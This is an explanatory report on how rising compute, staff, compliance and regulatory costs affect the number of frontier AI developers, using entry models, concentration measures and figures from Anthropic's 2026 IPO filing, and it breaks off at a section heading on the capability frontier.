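# Rising costs, barriers to entry and the consolidation of frontier AI developers

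## What does it mean to raise the cost of frontier AI, and whose costs rise?

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Frontier developers are companies that train models at or near that level. The best known are OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini). Followers are companies some months behind them that can often copy the leaders' methods cheaply. Several followers publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and adapt. The line between leader and follower moves with every release, so a company has to keep spending to stay at the frontier.

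The cost of staying at the frontier of AI can rise because an input runs short, as advanced chips and electricity have, or because a government imposes a new requirement, such as a permit, a payment to copyright holders or safety tests. Either way, some companies may drop out. We can't tell from economic theory alone how their departure would affect the pace of AI, meaning the rate at which the best available capability advances, whoever holds it. Progress might slow with fewer companies, or it might not, if those that remain end up with all the same chips and researchers.

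### What a frontier developer pays for

The most detailed public evidence comes from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus that US law requires before a company sells shares to the public. Anthropic priced the shares on 18 November 2026. The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share* (2026) reports that this was the first such sale by a major frontier developer. The accounts cover only one company, which is growing very fast. Google and Meta build their models inside much larger businesses, and their spending may divide differently.

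The largest cost is compute, meaning the chips, data centers and electricity that a developer uses to train and run its models. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first six months of 2026, nearly four times the $2.33 billion it spent in the same months of 2025. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026) lists cloud fees, data-center rent, equipment leases and energy bills in that total. Only $2.38 billion went to serving paying customers. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that free access accounted for at most another $640 million, which leaves at least $5.93 billion for training, research and the company's own use of Claude. That is about $1 billion a month, and it is the part of the spending most closely tied to the pace of AI development.

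Staff are the next scarce input. Anthropic employed about 940 people at the end of 2024 and 5,300 by the end of September 2026 (IBTimes UK, *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*, 2026). Its stock awards cost $2.2 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $286 million a year earlier. This excludes a large class of awards that Anthropic would begin to record as an expense only when it listed (NDTV Profit, *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus*, 2026). Such people are expensive because their skills take years to acquire, so higher pay cannot quickly produce more of them (Vipra and Korinek, *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, 2023).

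Data is harder to price. Developers collected much of their training text for free from the public internet, but Vipra and Korinek expected good text to run short, and noted that the large technology companies hold most private data. Developers can use models to generate synthetic training data instead, but this takes compute, so a shortage of data partly becomes a compute expense. Developers also pay for lawyers, teams that test models for dangerous abilities before release, outside auditors, and filters that screen requests once a model is in use. Selling the product costs money too. Anthropic's sales, marketing and partnership costs reached $3.2 billion in the half-year, as reported in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026), mostly because cloud companies that resell Claude keep a fee.

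### Fixed, sunk and marginal costs

A fixed cost does not depend on how much a company sells. Training a new model is the standard AI example, because it costs the same whether ten thousand people use the model or a hundred million do.

A sunk cost is one that a company cannot recover if it leaves the market. *Barriers to Entry* (Carlton, 2005) distinguishes sunk costs from fixed costs. Neither varies with output, but a company that shuts down recovers only its fixed costs. For example, a developer that owns its chips can sell them, but it cannot recover what it spent on electricity for a failed training run. Anthropic's compute contracts differ in how much of their cost is sunk. It has promised Google at least $114.5 billion through July 2033 and owes that minimum whether or not it uses the capacity, so the commitment is effectively sunk, apart from whatever Anthropic could earn by subletting.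 Its contract with SpaceXAI is worth up to $120.5 billion, but most of that is avoidable because either side can cancel on 90 days' notice after the initial periods end in January and March 2027.

For a developer selling access to a model, the marginal cost is the cost of answering one more request. Vipra and Korinek called this cost very low compared with the cost of training. Anthropic's accounts for early 2026 support this, since serving customers took about 15 cents of each dollar of revenue, down from 88 cents a year earlier. The average cost can also differ from the cost of the next request. In the third quarter of 2026, demand exceeded the capacity that Anthropic had reserved, and it bought $5.0 billion of short-term compute. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, quotes the company's explanation that such compute "currently costs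 significantly more" than multi-year compute. The short-term compute and a $2.0 billion charge for matching donations turned an operating profit of $974 million into a loss of $567 million.

Research has a marginal cost as well. The training run is a fixed cost when a company sets subscription prices, but when it decides how many experiments to run or how large to make its next model, it buys compute by the unit and can always buy a little less. A higher price per chip-hour therefore raises both the fixed cost of having a product and the marginal cost of research, which gives the company a reason to drop its least promising experiment. A flat annual fee raises only the fixed cost. The company has to decide whether to stay in the business, but if it stays, its next experiment costs the same as before.

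### What counts as a barrier to entry

A barrier to entry is, roughly, a cost or obstacle that keeps new companies out even though existing companies earn a profit. Economists have never agreed on a more exact definition. McAfee and Mialon (2004), in *Barriers to Entry in Antitrust Analysis*, trace the disagreement to Joe Bain and George Stigler. In 1956, Bain defined a barrier as any advantage that lets established sellers keep prices above the competitive level without attracting new firms. He found that industries with large capital requirements tended to have high profits, and he counted those requirements as barriers. Stigler responded in 1968 that only a cost that new firms must bear and existing firms do not counts as a barrier.

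An invented example shows how much the definitions differ. Suppose a competitive model costs $1 billion to train, including a normal return for investors, and over the model's life customers will together pay $3.6 billion more than it costs to serve them. If three developers split this equally, each takes $1.2 billion and makes $200 million of above-normal profit. If a fourth company trained its own model, each share would fall to $900 million, which is less than the training run costs, even before any price war. So the fourth company stays out, and the other three keep their profit. The training run is a barrier to entry on Bain's definition but not on Stigler's, because each of the three paid the same $1 billion that the fourth would have to pay.

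Harold Demsetz's argument, also from 1968, supports Stigler's side in this example. If the newcomer can bid for the customers on equal terms, Demsetz argued, the incumbents have no reason to expect extra profit. But equal terms are hard to achieve when the cost is sunk. The established developers have already spent their billion and would rather cut prices almost to marginal cost than lose their customers. The newcomer, which has yet to spend anything, knows they would do so.

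Some costs in AI are barriers to entry even under Stigler's definition, because newcomers bear them and incumbents do not. Vipra and Korinek point out that a new company must hire people away from the market leaders and pay them extra to join a company that is behind. The leaders do not pay that premium to keep them. A rule introduced after the leaders are established can have the same effect. If developers trained their early models on text they took for free, and a court then orders payment for all future training, a newcomer must pay for text that its rivals once used for free.

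Stigler's definition gives an awkward result for permits. Carlton borrows an example from Stigler in which a government limits an industry to 100 firms and sells the 100 licences on an open market. Every firm pays the going price for a licence and earns a normal return, so by this definition there is no barrier, even though a 101st firm cannot operate. Carlton thinks that calling this "no barrier" mangles the English language. The choice of definition has decided lawsuits. McAfee and Mialon cite a 1984 case against AT&T in which the court treated the need for large capital outlays as a barrier, and a 1986 insurance case in which another court used Stigler's test and found none.

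Bain's definition of a barrier to entry is more useful for asking how many companies will be training frontier models in three years, because a company that cannot earn back its training run will not be among them, whatever its rivals once paid. Carlton objects that Bain and Stigler both asked about the long run, when the practical question is how fast entry happens. McAfee and Mialon account for this with what they call an antitrust barrier, a cost that delays entry and does harm by the delay. Sunk costs delay entry in this way when the size of the market is uncertain, because a company gains by waiting before it commits money it cannot get back. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said the company would go bankrupt if he bought compute for tenfold annual growth and got fivefold growth.

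### Measuring concentration

Concentration is how far a market belongs to a few companies. Counting them is the simplest measure, but a count treats a giant and a minnow alike. Adding up the shares of the largest two or four companies corrects for that and ignores everyone else. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, or HHI, uses the whole distribution. It is the sum of the squared market shares, in percent:

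HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + s_N²

Squaring market shares gives large companies extra weight in the index. The US Justice Department's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* (2024) gives the example of four firms with 30, 30, 20 and 20 percent of a market, for an index of 900 + 900 + 400 + 400 = 2,600. If one of the smaller firms leaves and its customers spread over the others in proportion to their size, the shares become 37.5, 37.5 and 25 percent, and the index rises to about 3,440. The top two firms' combined share rises from 60 to 75 percent, and the number of firms falls from four to three.

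The Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration runs from near zero to 10,000, for a monopoly, and US competition authorities generally call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. N equal firms give an index of 10,000/N, and unequal shares raise it, so any market with five or fewer firms is above that threshold. If only a handful of companies can train a frontier model, the market was highly concentrated before any new costs were added.

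The result also depends on what the shares measure. Vipra and Korinek used visits to chatbot websites and company valuations, but they could have used revenue, compute or places among the top-scoring models. These measures can differ, since a company with few customers may own many chips. A high index does not prove that rivalry is weak, either. Carlton, following the economist John Sutton, points out that fierce competition can cause concentration by driving prices so low that only a few firms survive. *Concentrating Intelligence*, a later paper by Korinek and Vipra, finds that the leading AI companies compete fiercely but expects economies of scale to push them towards concentration.

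### How costs rise, and for whom

Most pressures on frontier developers raise both fixed and marginal costs. The table below sorts these costs using the definitions above, though the details of a particular law can move an item from one column to the other.

| Source of higher cost | Fixed part | Marginal part |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce chips | A larger bill for a training run of a given size | Dearer experiments, dearer answers to customers |
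| Scarce power | Grid connections and upgrades | Energy for each chip-hour |
| Permits | Applications, licence fees, waiting time | Little, unless the fee rises with capacity |
| Copyright | Settlements, flat licences for training data | Royalties that rise with use |
| Liability | Legal staff, minimum insurance | Expected damages, which grow with the number of users |
| Safety rules | Tests, audits and paperwork for each model | Screening of requests; any charge on research compute |

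A power shortage and new regulation can come at the same time. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered all six regional grid operators under its jurisdiction to justify or reform their rules for connecting data centers. Anthropic had promised in February to pay the full cost of grid upgrades for its own data centers. A company with tens of billions in the bank can make that promise more easily than a start-up.

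Whose costs rise depends on the form the increase takes. A compliance team of a given size costs a small developer as much as a large one. Higher chip prices raise each company's bill roughly in proportion to its use, though companies with long contracts are affected later than those that buy month by month. If a rule exempts models already on the market, newcomers bear its whole cost. Costs can also rise when suppliers have trouble borrowing. Anthropic warned its investors that some of its suppliers depend on outside financing to buy chips, and that if financing becomes scarce or expensive, the promised capacity may arrive late, cost more or not arrive.

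### Three possible outcomes

If costs rise and some developers leave, the best models may improve more slowly than they would have, because the remaining companies do less research or feel less pressure to hurry. This would happen only if the companies that left had been helping to improve the best models, or putting pressure on the companies that were.

Another possibility is that the pace stays the same at first but the field becomes easier to coordinate. Two developers may both race, moving faster or spending less on safety than either would without a rival, even if both would prefer that neither raced. This can be a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither developer can do better by changing its own choice while the other's stays the same. The way out is a common limit on speed or research effort that binds every frontier developer at once, and three companies may find it easier to agree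 on such a limit than ten would. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentator's close reading of the prospectus, concludes that Anthropic will admit outside evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the whole industry does.

The remaining possibility is that fewer companies advance the frontier as fast as before. The survivors would take over the others' customers, hire their researchers and rent the chips they gave up. Vipra and Korinek saw a safety argument for concentration, since companies under less competitive pressure may rush less and take more account of the accidents they could cause. The harms they listed include regulatory capture, where an industry comes to steer its own regulator, and an economy that depends on one or two models with the same flaws. If the pace does not change and nobody agrees on a common rule, the public bears those harms without gaining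 any extra time.

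## Why would a higher cost drive out smaller developers first?

To stay in business, a developer must earn enough from customers, beyond the cost of serving them, to cover training, staff and compliance. A small developer has to spread the same costs over fewer customers, so when those costs rise, it usually fails before a large developer does. Economists' standard model of how many companies a market can support is simple enough to work through by hand.

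### How many developers can a market support?

In the model's first stage, companies decide whether to enter, and each entrant pays a fixed cost F. In the second, the entrants compete for customers, knowing how many rivals they have. *Entry Games and Free Entry Equilibria* (2019), a survey chapter, points out that with this sequence no company can use its market strategy to keep others out, because entry has already happened.

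Suppose that N identical developers have entered. The price that buyers will pay is P = a − bQ, where Q is the total amount sold, a is the highest price any buyer would pay, and b is how far the price must fall to sell one more unit. Serving a unit costs c. Each developer decides how much to sell, taking its rivals' sales as given, which economists call Cournot competition. A developer that sells one more unit gains the margin on that unit, a − bQ − c, but pushes the price down by b on all q units it sells. It therefore expands until the two are equal:

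a − bQ − c = bq

Identical developers sell equal amounts, so Q = Nq. Solving for q gives sales of (a − c)/(b(N + 1)) for each developer, at a margin of (a − c)/(N + 1) per unit. Multiplying the two gives what each developer earns before paying its fixed cost:

earnings = S/(N + 1)², where S = (a − c)²/b

S is the size of the market, which grows when buyers value the product more or when serving them gets cheaper. An extra developer reduces every developer's earnings, since each then sells less and at a lower margin.

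Mankiw and Whinston (1986), in *Free entry and social inefficiency*, state the free-entry condition in two parts. Every company that has entered must at least cover its fixed cost, and one more company would make a loss:

S/(N + 1)² ≥ F > S/(N + 2)²

N is therefore the largest whole number that does not exceed √(S/F) − 1. In a market with S = 400 (for example, where a − c is 20 and b is 1), five developers would earn 11.1 each and six would earn 8.2 each, so at most five can cover a fixed cost of 10. If F doubles to 20, at most three can cover it, and if F is 40, at most two can.

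Developers leave in steps as F rises. None leave when F rises from 10 to 11, but just above 11.1 the fifth developer loses money. The other four stay until F passes 16. The number of developers depends only on the ratio of S to F, so it stays the same if training costs and the market both double.

A higher marginal cost reduces S instead. Suppose more expensive chips raise the cost of serving customers enough to cut a − c by a fifth. S falls to 0.8² × 400 = 256. Five developers would then earn 7.1 each, which does not cover F = 10, while four would earn 10.2 each. One developer therefore leaves, even though the cost of training has not changed.

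In the Cournot model, developers always keep some margin, however many of them compete. If customers saw rival models as interchangeable and developers competed purely on price, the price would fall to marginal cost and nobody could recover F. Economists call this Bertrand competition, and with any fixed cost, only one company survives it. INET's *Neural Network Effects*, a summary of Korinek and Vipra's research for the Institute for New Economic Thinking, compared the AI market of late 2024 to this case, because some observers thought the leaders' prices barely covered their variable costs. Anthropic's low serving costs in early 2026 suggest that frontier developers do earn margins of the kind the Cournot model assumes, though this evidence comes from one company during a shortage of compute.

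### Less research in total, richer survivors

Now divide the fixed cost into research and compliance. Let research take 10 in every case and compliance take whatever remains.

| Fixed cost F | Of which compliance | Developers | Total research | Earnings of each before F | Profit of each after F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 5 | 50 | 11.1 | 1.1 |
| 20 | 10 | 3 | 30 | 25.0 | 5.0 |
| 40 | 30 | 2 | 20 | 44.4 | 4.4 |

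Total research spending falls by 60 percent across the table, entirely because companies leave. Each remaining company still spends 10 on research, although its revenue rises because it has more customers and a higher margin. The model fixes research spending at 10 per company, so we can't use it to tell whether a company with more revenue would spend the extra money on a bigger training run.

Customers pay more when developers leave. The margin on each unit doubles, from 3.3 with five developers to 6.7 with two, and total sales fall by a fifth. But five developers may not be better than three for the economy as a whole. Mankiw and Whinston showed that a market like this one attracts too many companies, because part of what a newcomer earns is business taken from the others. In their linear example, seven companies enter when three would be best, and thirteen enter when five would be best.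 They concluded that a government could improve the outcome with an entry tax, such as a licence fee.

The effect of a higher cost on total benefit depends a lot on whether the cost is a tax or real work. In the example with S = 400, total benefit is buyers' gains plus developers' earnings, minus the resources spent on fixed costs. Five developers at F = 10 give a total of 144. If the government adds an entry tax of 10, three developers remain and the total rises to 157.5, since the government can spend the tax on something else. If developers instead use up the extra 10 on compliance work, the total falls to 127.5, so the work would have to prevent at least 17 worth of harm to be worth doing. These totals assume that the five companies' research is pure duplication. Mankiw and Whinston found that free entry can produce too few companies when customers value variety, and it could also do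 so if developers learned from one another's experiments.

### When developers differ in size

With identical developers, the model determines how many leave but not which ones. Suppose instead that two leaders each serve a unit at cost c and a smaller developer serves it at c + 4, perhaps because it pays more for compute. (A weaker AI model that sells for 4 less has the same effect.) With a − c still at 20 and b at 1, the leaders each sell 6 units and earn 36, while the smaller developer sells 2 and earns 4.

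At a fixed cost of 3, all three developers stay, although the small one makes a profit of only 1. If the fixed cost rises to 5 for everyone, the small developer leaves and the leaders divide its customers. Each leader then earns 44.4 before fixed costs, so its profit after fixed costs rises from 33 to 39.4 even though it pays 2 more.

Overlap among investors can make such exits more likely. Vives and Vravosinos (2024), in *Free entry in a Cournot market with overlapping ownership*, find that when the same investors own parts of several companies, a rise in entry costs deters more entry than it otherwise would. An investor with a stake in the existing companies loses money on that stake when a newcomer takes their customers, so it has less reason to back the newcomer. According to *Concentrating Intelligence*, in 2024 Alphabet owned Google DeepMind and part of Anthropic, and Nvidia had invested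 in OpenAI, Mistral, Inflection and Perplexity. In October of that year, OpenAI required its new investors not to back its rivals, which reduces overlap but also leaves those rivals with fewer potential investors.

### Raising rivals' costs

A market leader may want to impose a cost that it also has to pay, if that cost can help it. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) makes this argument for a market with one dominant company and a fringe of small competitors. Each fringe company is too small to affect the price, so it sells until its marginal cost equals the price. The dominant company serves the remaining customers and sets the price that maximizes its profit.

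Suppose a new rule adds $2 to the fringe's marginal cost. The fringe then sells less at any given price, which leaves more demand for the dominant company. How far the price rises depends on how buyers and the fringe respond. If each $1 increase in price leads the fringe to supply as many extra units as buyers give up, the price rises by half of the fringe's extra cost, or $1, with the dominant company's sales held constant. If the rule costs the dominant company only 60 cents per unit, it gains 40 cents on each unit it already sells. In Salop and Scheffman's general condition, the dominant company profits if the price it can charge for its original output rises by more than its own average cost. If buyers can easily switch to something else, the price hardly rises and the strategy fails.

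Salop and Scheffman thought companies would find raising rivals' costs more attractive than predatory pricing, in which a company sells at a loss until its rivals give up. Raising rivals' costs is profitable immediately, doesn't require large financial reserves, and works even if the rivals stay in business. One of their examples was a mandatory product standard that costs the dominant company almost nothing to meet. Another came from a court case that the economist Oliver Williamson had analysed, in which an industry-wide wage contract hurt small companies more because they used more labour per unit of output. A leading company can also raise its rivals' costs by spending more on research or advertising if they have to match it.

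Salop and Scheffman's argument mainly concerns costs that rise with output. Hviid and Olczak (2015), in *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs*, applied it to fixed costs and got a stronger result. A company normally loses from a variable cost that affects it and its rivals equally. But it can gain from a fixed cost that hits it as hard as its rivals, or harder, provided it stays in the market and a rival leaves.

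In the earlier example, five identical developers with F = 10 each make a profit of 1.1. If one of them could raise everybody's fixed cost to just above 11.1, one developer would leave and the other four would make about 4.9 each. If it could choose any level, it would raise F to just above 44.4, where a second developer can't survive, and make a monopoly profit of about 55.6. But at F = 15, the four remaining developers would make only 1.0 each, slightly less than before. So a developer that supports an expensive rule to get rid of competitors may lose more from the higher cost than it gains from their exit.

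The weak point is that the company pushing for the higher cost must stay in the market, and among five equal companies it could be the one that leaves. Hviid and Olczak answer that pushing for a higher cost makes sense only for a company that intends to stay, so its rivals should conclude that one of them will have to leave. That is a lot of reasoning to expect of a start-up's board. In practice, a large cash reserve or a long compute contract is probably a more convincing sign that a company will stay.

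Neither pair of economists studied AI, and we can't infer a company's motives from their models. A leading developer that supports a safety rule because it fears accidents gets the same advantage over small rivals as one that supports the rule to drive them out, so we can't tell the two apart by their profits.

### Why spending escalates as the market grows

AI developers choose most of F themselves, although so far it has been treated as set from outside. They spend a billion dollars on a training run because customers prefer the better model and rivals are spending a billion too. In *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991), John Sutton called this kind of spending an endogenous sunk cost, meaning one whose size is determined by competition. His main examples were research and advertising.

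A bigger market has room for more companies if F is fixed. But if F is endogenous, as Sutton proposed, a bigger market makes it worth spending more on quality, so the cost of competing grows along with sales. Sutton compared food and drink industries in six large economies. Larger markets could be much less concentrated in industries where advertising mattered little, such as salt and sugar, but a few companies stayed dominant in heavily advertised industries however large the market became.

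A simple version shows why. Suppose that buyers spend a fixed total of M and judge models by quality per dollar. With N equal developers, each earns M/N² before paying for quality. Raising quality by 1 percent raises a developer's quality spending by β percent. Each developer keeps improving until the last improvement only just pays for itself, which happens at spending of 2M(N − 1)²/(βN³). New developers enter until this spending uses up all their earnings. Setting the two equal gives

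(N − 1)²/N = β/2

M has dropped out, so market size no longer affects the number of developers. If β is 8/3, the market supports three developers. With M = 900, each earns 100 and spends 100 on quality. With M = 9,000, there are still three, and each earns 1,000 and spends 1,000. If a competitive model still cost 100, the larger market would support nine developers.

Sutton's argument fits AI rather well. *Concentrating Intelligence* notes that scaling laws, the measured relationships between training compute and model performance, let developers predict roughly how much a model will improve if they spend more on it. Developers have acted on these predictions, increasing compute per frontier model by a factor of about 4.1 a year over 15 years. Spending on that compute grew by a factor of about 3.1 a year, since chips got cheaper. But scaling laws describe performance on test text, and Sutton's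 argument also depends on customers paying for the improvement. If most customers were satisfied with last year's model, developers would lose the funding for further increases in spending.

When costs are endogenous, a flat compliance bill matters less at the frontier than it did in the first model. Anthropic spends roughly $1 billion a month on research and training, so a compliance team costing $50 million a year would amount to about a day and a half of that spending. The same team could put a company with a total budget of $100 million out of business. By contrast, in the simple version above, doubling the price of compute leaves the number of developers at three. Each spends as much as before but gets a model of about 23 percent lower quality. Higher input prices might therefore slow the whole field without reducing the number of developers.

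### Do foundation models tend towards monopoly?

Foundation models are large models that a company trains once and then adapts to many uses. In the 2023 version of their analysis, Vipra and Korinek concluded that the most capable ones tend towards natural monopoly, a market that one company can serve more cheaply than two. They expected intense competition among models behind the frontier. At that time, OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of all other models.

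By the time Korinek and Vipra revised their paper in November 2024, 16 developers had models that outscored the original GPT-4 on a popular leaderboard. The revised paper kept the argument, also expressed by the entry formula, that a market of a given size can support fewer developers as the investment needed for a leading model grows. It added three forces that help whoever is ahead. Users tend to stick with the model they know. A developer with more users collects more data to train on. And a developer with the best internal model can use it to write code and build the next one faster, which might let a leader pull ahead permanently.

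They compared frontier AI development to digital platforms such as search engines and social networks, where many companies lost money for years until most gave up and the survivors started charging monopoly prices. A crowded field does not contradict this theory, since investors may be funding a dozen loss-making developers because each hopes to be the survivor.

The same paper lists reasons why the field might stay crowded. The market is growing along with the cost, and Korinek and Vipra did not know which would grow faster, so they could not say whether S/F would rise or fall. Network effects are weaker than for platforms, because one person gets little benefit from other people using the same chatbot. The data advantage may also run out. The economist Joshua Gans has shown that if extra data soon stops helping much, learning from users can even favour the company that is behind.

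Korinek and Vipra's most striking counterexample is xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, whose Grok-2 model reached the top three on the leaderboard within 17 months of the company's founding. They took this as a sign that the market is open to anyone willing to spend enough. Almost no one can spend that much, so the case shows only that a very rich newcomer can enter. A good model is also not enough to attract customers. In 2023, OpenAI's models, sold by OpenAI and Microsoft, accounted for 69 percent of spending on generative AI. A year later, users comparing answers preferred the top-ranked model to the fourth-ranked one only 58 percent of the time, yet OpenAI remained well ahead in users and revenue.

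*Why artificial intelligence is creating fundamental challenges for competition policy* (2024), from the Brussels economics think tank Bruegel, was more pessimistic about small developers. Meta's planned training system alone would cost more than $10 billion, and Bruegel expected that only the very largest companies could pay for such systems, and that even they might need to pool resources. But it also pointed out that a start-up priced out of the frontier can train smaller models for particular tasks or build products on someone else's model. Rising costs may therefore drive a developer away from the frontier without putting it out of business.

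### When the effect reverses

A higher cost does not always favour large developers. In the earlier example, two leaders and a small developer each pay a fixed cost of 3 and make profits of 33, 33 and 1. If a rule adds a fixed cost of 2 but exempts small companies, the small developer keeps its profit of 1 and each leader's profit falls to 31. If the rule instead charges the leaders 2 for every unit they sell, some of their customers move to the small developer. Its earnings before the fixed cost rise from 4 to 9, while each leader's fall from 36 to 25.

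A charge proportional to sales hurts small developers less than a flat fee does, but it does not fully remove their disadvantage. A charge of 1 per unit cuts the small developer's earnings from 4 to about 3.1, just enough to survive. A flat fee that raised the same money would be 4.4 per company and would drive the small developer out. The proportional charge still takes 23 percent of the small developer's earnings and only 8 percent of a leader's, because the small developer already had a thinner margin. A tax on profits after fixed costs would drive nobody out in this model, since a company with no profit would pay nothing.

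Renting compute by the hour helps small developers in a more limited way. A developer that rents does not need to build a data center to get started and can stop paying when it fails, so less of the cost is sunk. But short-term compute can come at a high premium, as Anthropic found in 2026. The company supplying the compute may also be a competitor. Bruegel describes start-ups that get compute from large technology companies in exchange for access to the start-ups' latest models, while competing with those companies' own models.

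The strongest reversal occurs when smaller companies can copy the leaders cheaply. Suppose that a leader's fixed cost rises to 40, while a follower can imitate the leaders for 3. Two leaders alone would earn 44.4 each, enough to cover their fixed costs. With one follower in the market, they earn only 36 each, so one leader has to leave. The follower, the smallest company, stays and now earns 16. If more followers can copy just as cheaply, a fourth will find it worth entering. The last leader then earns 36 and cannot pay for its training, which would leave the followers with nobody to copy.

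In practice, copying is slower and less complete than this, and a leader earns money during its months ahead. But some competitors do not need to cover their costs from sales. Meta gave away its Llama models partly because its main business is advertising, which free models did not threaten. The free-entry condition does not bind such a company, which can stay in a market that would drive out a developer dependent on subscriptions. How much copying helps other developers depends on how much the leaders disclose. Korinek and Vipra observed that most labs published their model designs quite freely before ChatGPT, but that competition has since ended this practice, making it harder for newcomers to catch up.

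## Has the number of frontier developers fallen as costs have risen?

Under the entry model, developers leave if fixed costs rise faster than the market grows. Since 2023, the cost of training a frontier model has roughly doubled each year, or more, yet the number of companies making language models has risen about fivefold. The group with the most compute has stayed small, and its members have hardly changed since 2024. At least four smaller developers stopped competing to build large models in 2024. The remaining smaller developers faced a severe compute shortage in 2026, but investors kept funding many of them.

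### Estimates of training cost

The best-known estimate of how fast training costs have risen comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. In *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) studied 41 models released up to the end of 2023, each among the ten most compute-intensive at its release. They found that the cost of the final training run had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016 (90 percent confidence interval: 2.0 to 2.9).

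A developer can use its chips again after a training run, so Cottier and colleagues charged each run only for the value that the chips lost while it lasted. They assumed that chips lose value as fast as newer ones improve in performance per dollar, which leaves a chip worth about 72 percent of its purchase price after a year. Their formula is approximately

hardware cost of a run = value of a chip at the start × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.32

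where 8,760 is the number of hours in a year and 0.32 is the yearly rate of loss. Suppose a developer buys 10,000 chips for $30,000 each and starts a 100-day training run a year later. Each chip is then worth about $21,700 and loses about $1,900 during the run. The run therefore costs $19 million in hardware, although the developer paid $300 million for the chips. Cottier and colleagues added the cost of electricity to this.

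Cottier and colleagues estimated that GPT-4, released in March 2023, cost $40 million to train, on hardware that cost about $800 million to buy. The hardware figure is a better guide to what a newcomer would have to raise if it could not rent hardware. If costs kept growing 2.4-fold a year, the most expensive publicly announced training run would cost more than $1 billion by around the start of 2027, and Cottier and colleagues expected that only the best-funded organizations could afford that.

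"The rising costs of training frontier AI models" checked its cost trend against cloud rental prices, which gave costs about twice as high but almost the same growth rate. It also estimated staff costs for four models, at 29 to 49 percent of total development cost. It assumed that experiments and failed attempts raised the compute bill to between 1.2 and 4 times that of the final run. Later evidence points to the upper part of that range. Epoch AI found that final training runs took up less than half of research compute at OpenAI in 2024, and also at MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they went public. To compete, a developer therefore has to pay for experiments and failed attempts as well as the final run.

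The latest figures are harder to reconcile. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, puts the growth in training costs at 3.5 times a year. But Poleg's *The price of the frontier* plots Epoch's estimate for the most expensive run to date and shows only a tenfold rise between GPT-4 and July 2026, or about 2 times a year. Starting from $40 million, tenfold growth gives a record of about $400 million, while growth of 3.5 times a year would give about $2.6 billion.

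The gap exists partly because the two figures measure different things. The 3.5 figure describes a trend across many models, whereas the record rises only when someone can estimate the cost of a new model. Leading developers now publish little about their training runs, so the true record may be well above $400 million. Dario Amodei said in 2024 that a single run would cost close to $1 billion that year, but two years later public estimates were still in the hundreds of millions.

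Total spending by company is better documented. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. That quarter's compute cost as much as everything Anthropic spent in 2025, about $9.7 billion by Epoch's estimate. Epoch estimates that Anthropic's compute spending quadruples each year and OpenAI's triples. These totals include the cost of serving customers, so they overstate the growth in research spending, but a rival would have to spend roughly as much to offer a similar product at a similar scale.

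### Counting developers

*Artificial Intelligence markets*, a report by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), found that the number of developers making language models for tasks such as reasoning and coding rose from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026. The number of models available rose from 22 to 453. Some of the increase may come from wider coverage by Artificial Analysis, the benchmarking company that supplied much of the OECD's data, but wider coverage alone seems unlikely to explain a fivefold rise in developers.

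Most of these developers are followers. The OECD also counts how many reach what it calls the AI Economic Frontier, the best performance that a buyer can get at each price. That number rose from 2 to 8 over three years. A model can be on the economic frontier without being anywhere near the most capable, as an invented example shows:

| Model | Quality score | Price per million words | On the economic frontier? |
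|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | $10.00 | Yes, nothing scores higher |
| B | 50 | $2.00 | Yes, nothing as good is cheaper |
| C | 45 | $3.00 | No, B is better and cheaper |
| D | 30 | $0.10 | Yes, nothing as good is cheaper |

Three of these four models are on the economic frontier, but only A is on the capability frontier. If four different companies made them, a regulator worried about the most dangerous abilities would care mainly about the company that made A. The rise from 2 to 8 therefore shows that buyers have more good options at various prices, not that eight companies can build the most capable models.

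Followers have multiplied partly because reaching any given level of ability gets cheaper every year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of running a model at a fixed level of benchmark performance has fallen by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. The OECD's price index fell by nearly 80 percent between January 2024 and April 2026, or by about half each year. The index may have fallen more slowly because it averages over the whole market, including buyers who stay with expensive models.

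Arcee AI, a small American company with about $40 million in total funding, is an example of how cheaply a developer can now follow the leaders. According to The Decoder's *Arcee AI spent half its venture capital*, it trained a model with about 400 billion parameters on 2,048 Nvidia chips in 33 days. The run cost roughly $20 million, half of what Epoch estimated for GPT-4. Arcee reported a score fairly close to that of a recent leader, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, on PinchBench, a test of how well models carry out tasks as agents (91.9 against 93.3). Its model was well behind on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions (76.3 against 89.2).

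The number of models above a fixed threshold of training compute also grows over time. The first known model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations was xAI's Grok-3 in February 2025, and Epoch AI projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The projection extends past trends and counts models, so one company may account for several. A law that applied above a fixed threshold would cover more and more models that are no longer at the frontier.

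### Who is at the capability frontier?

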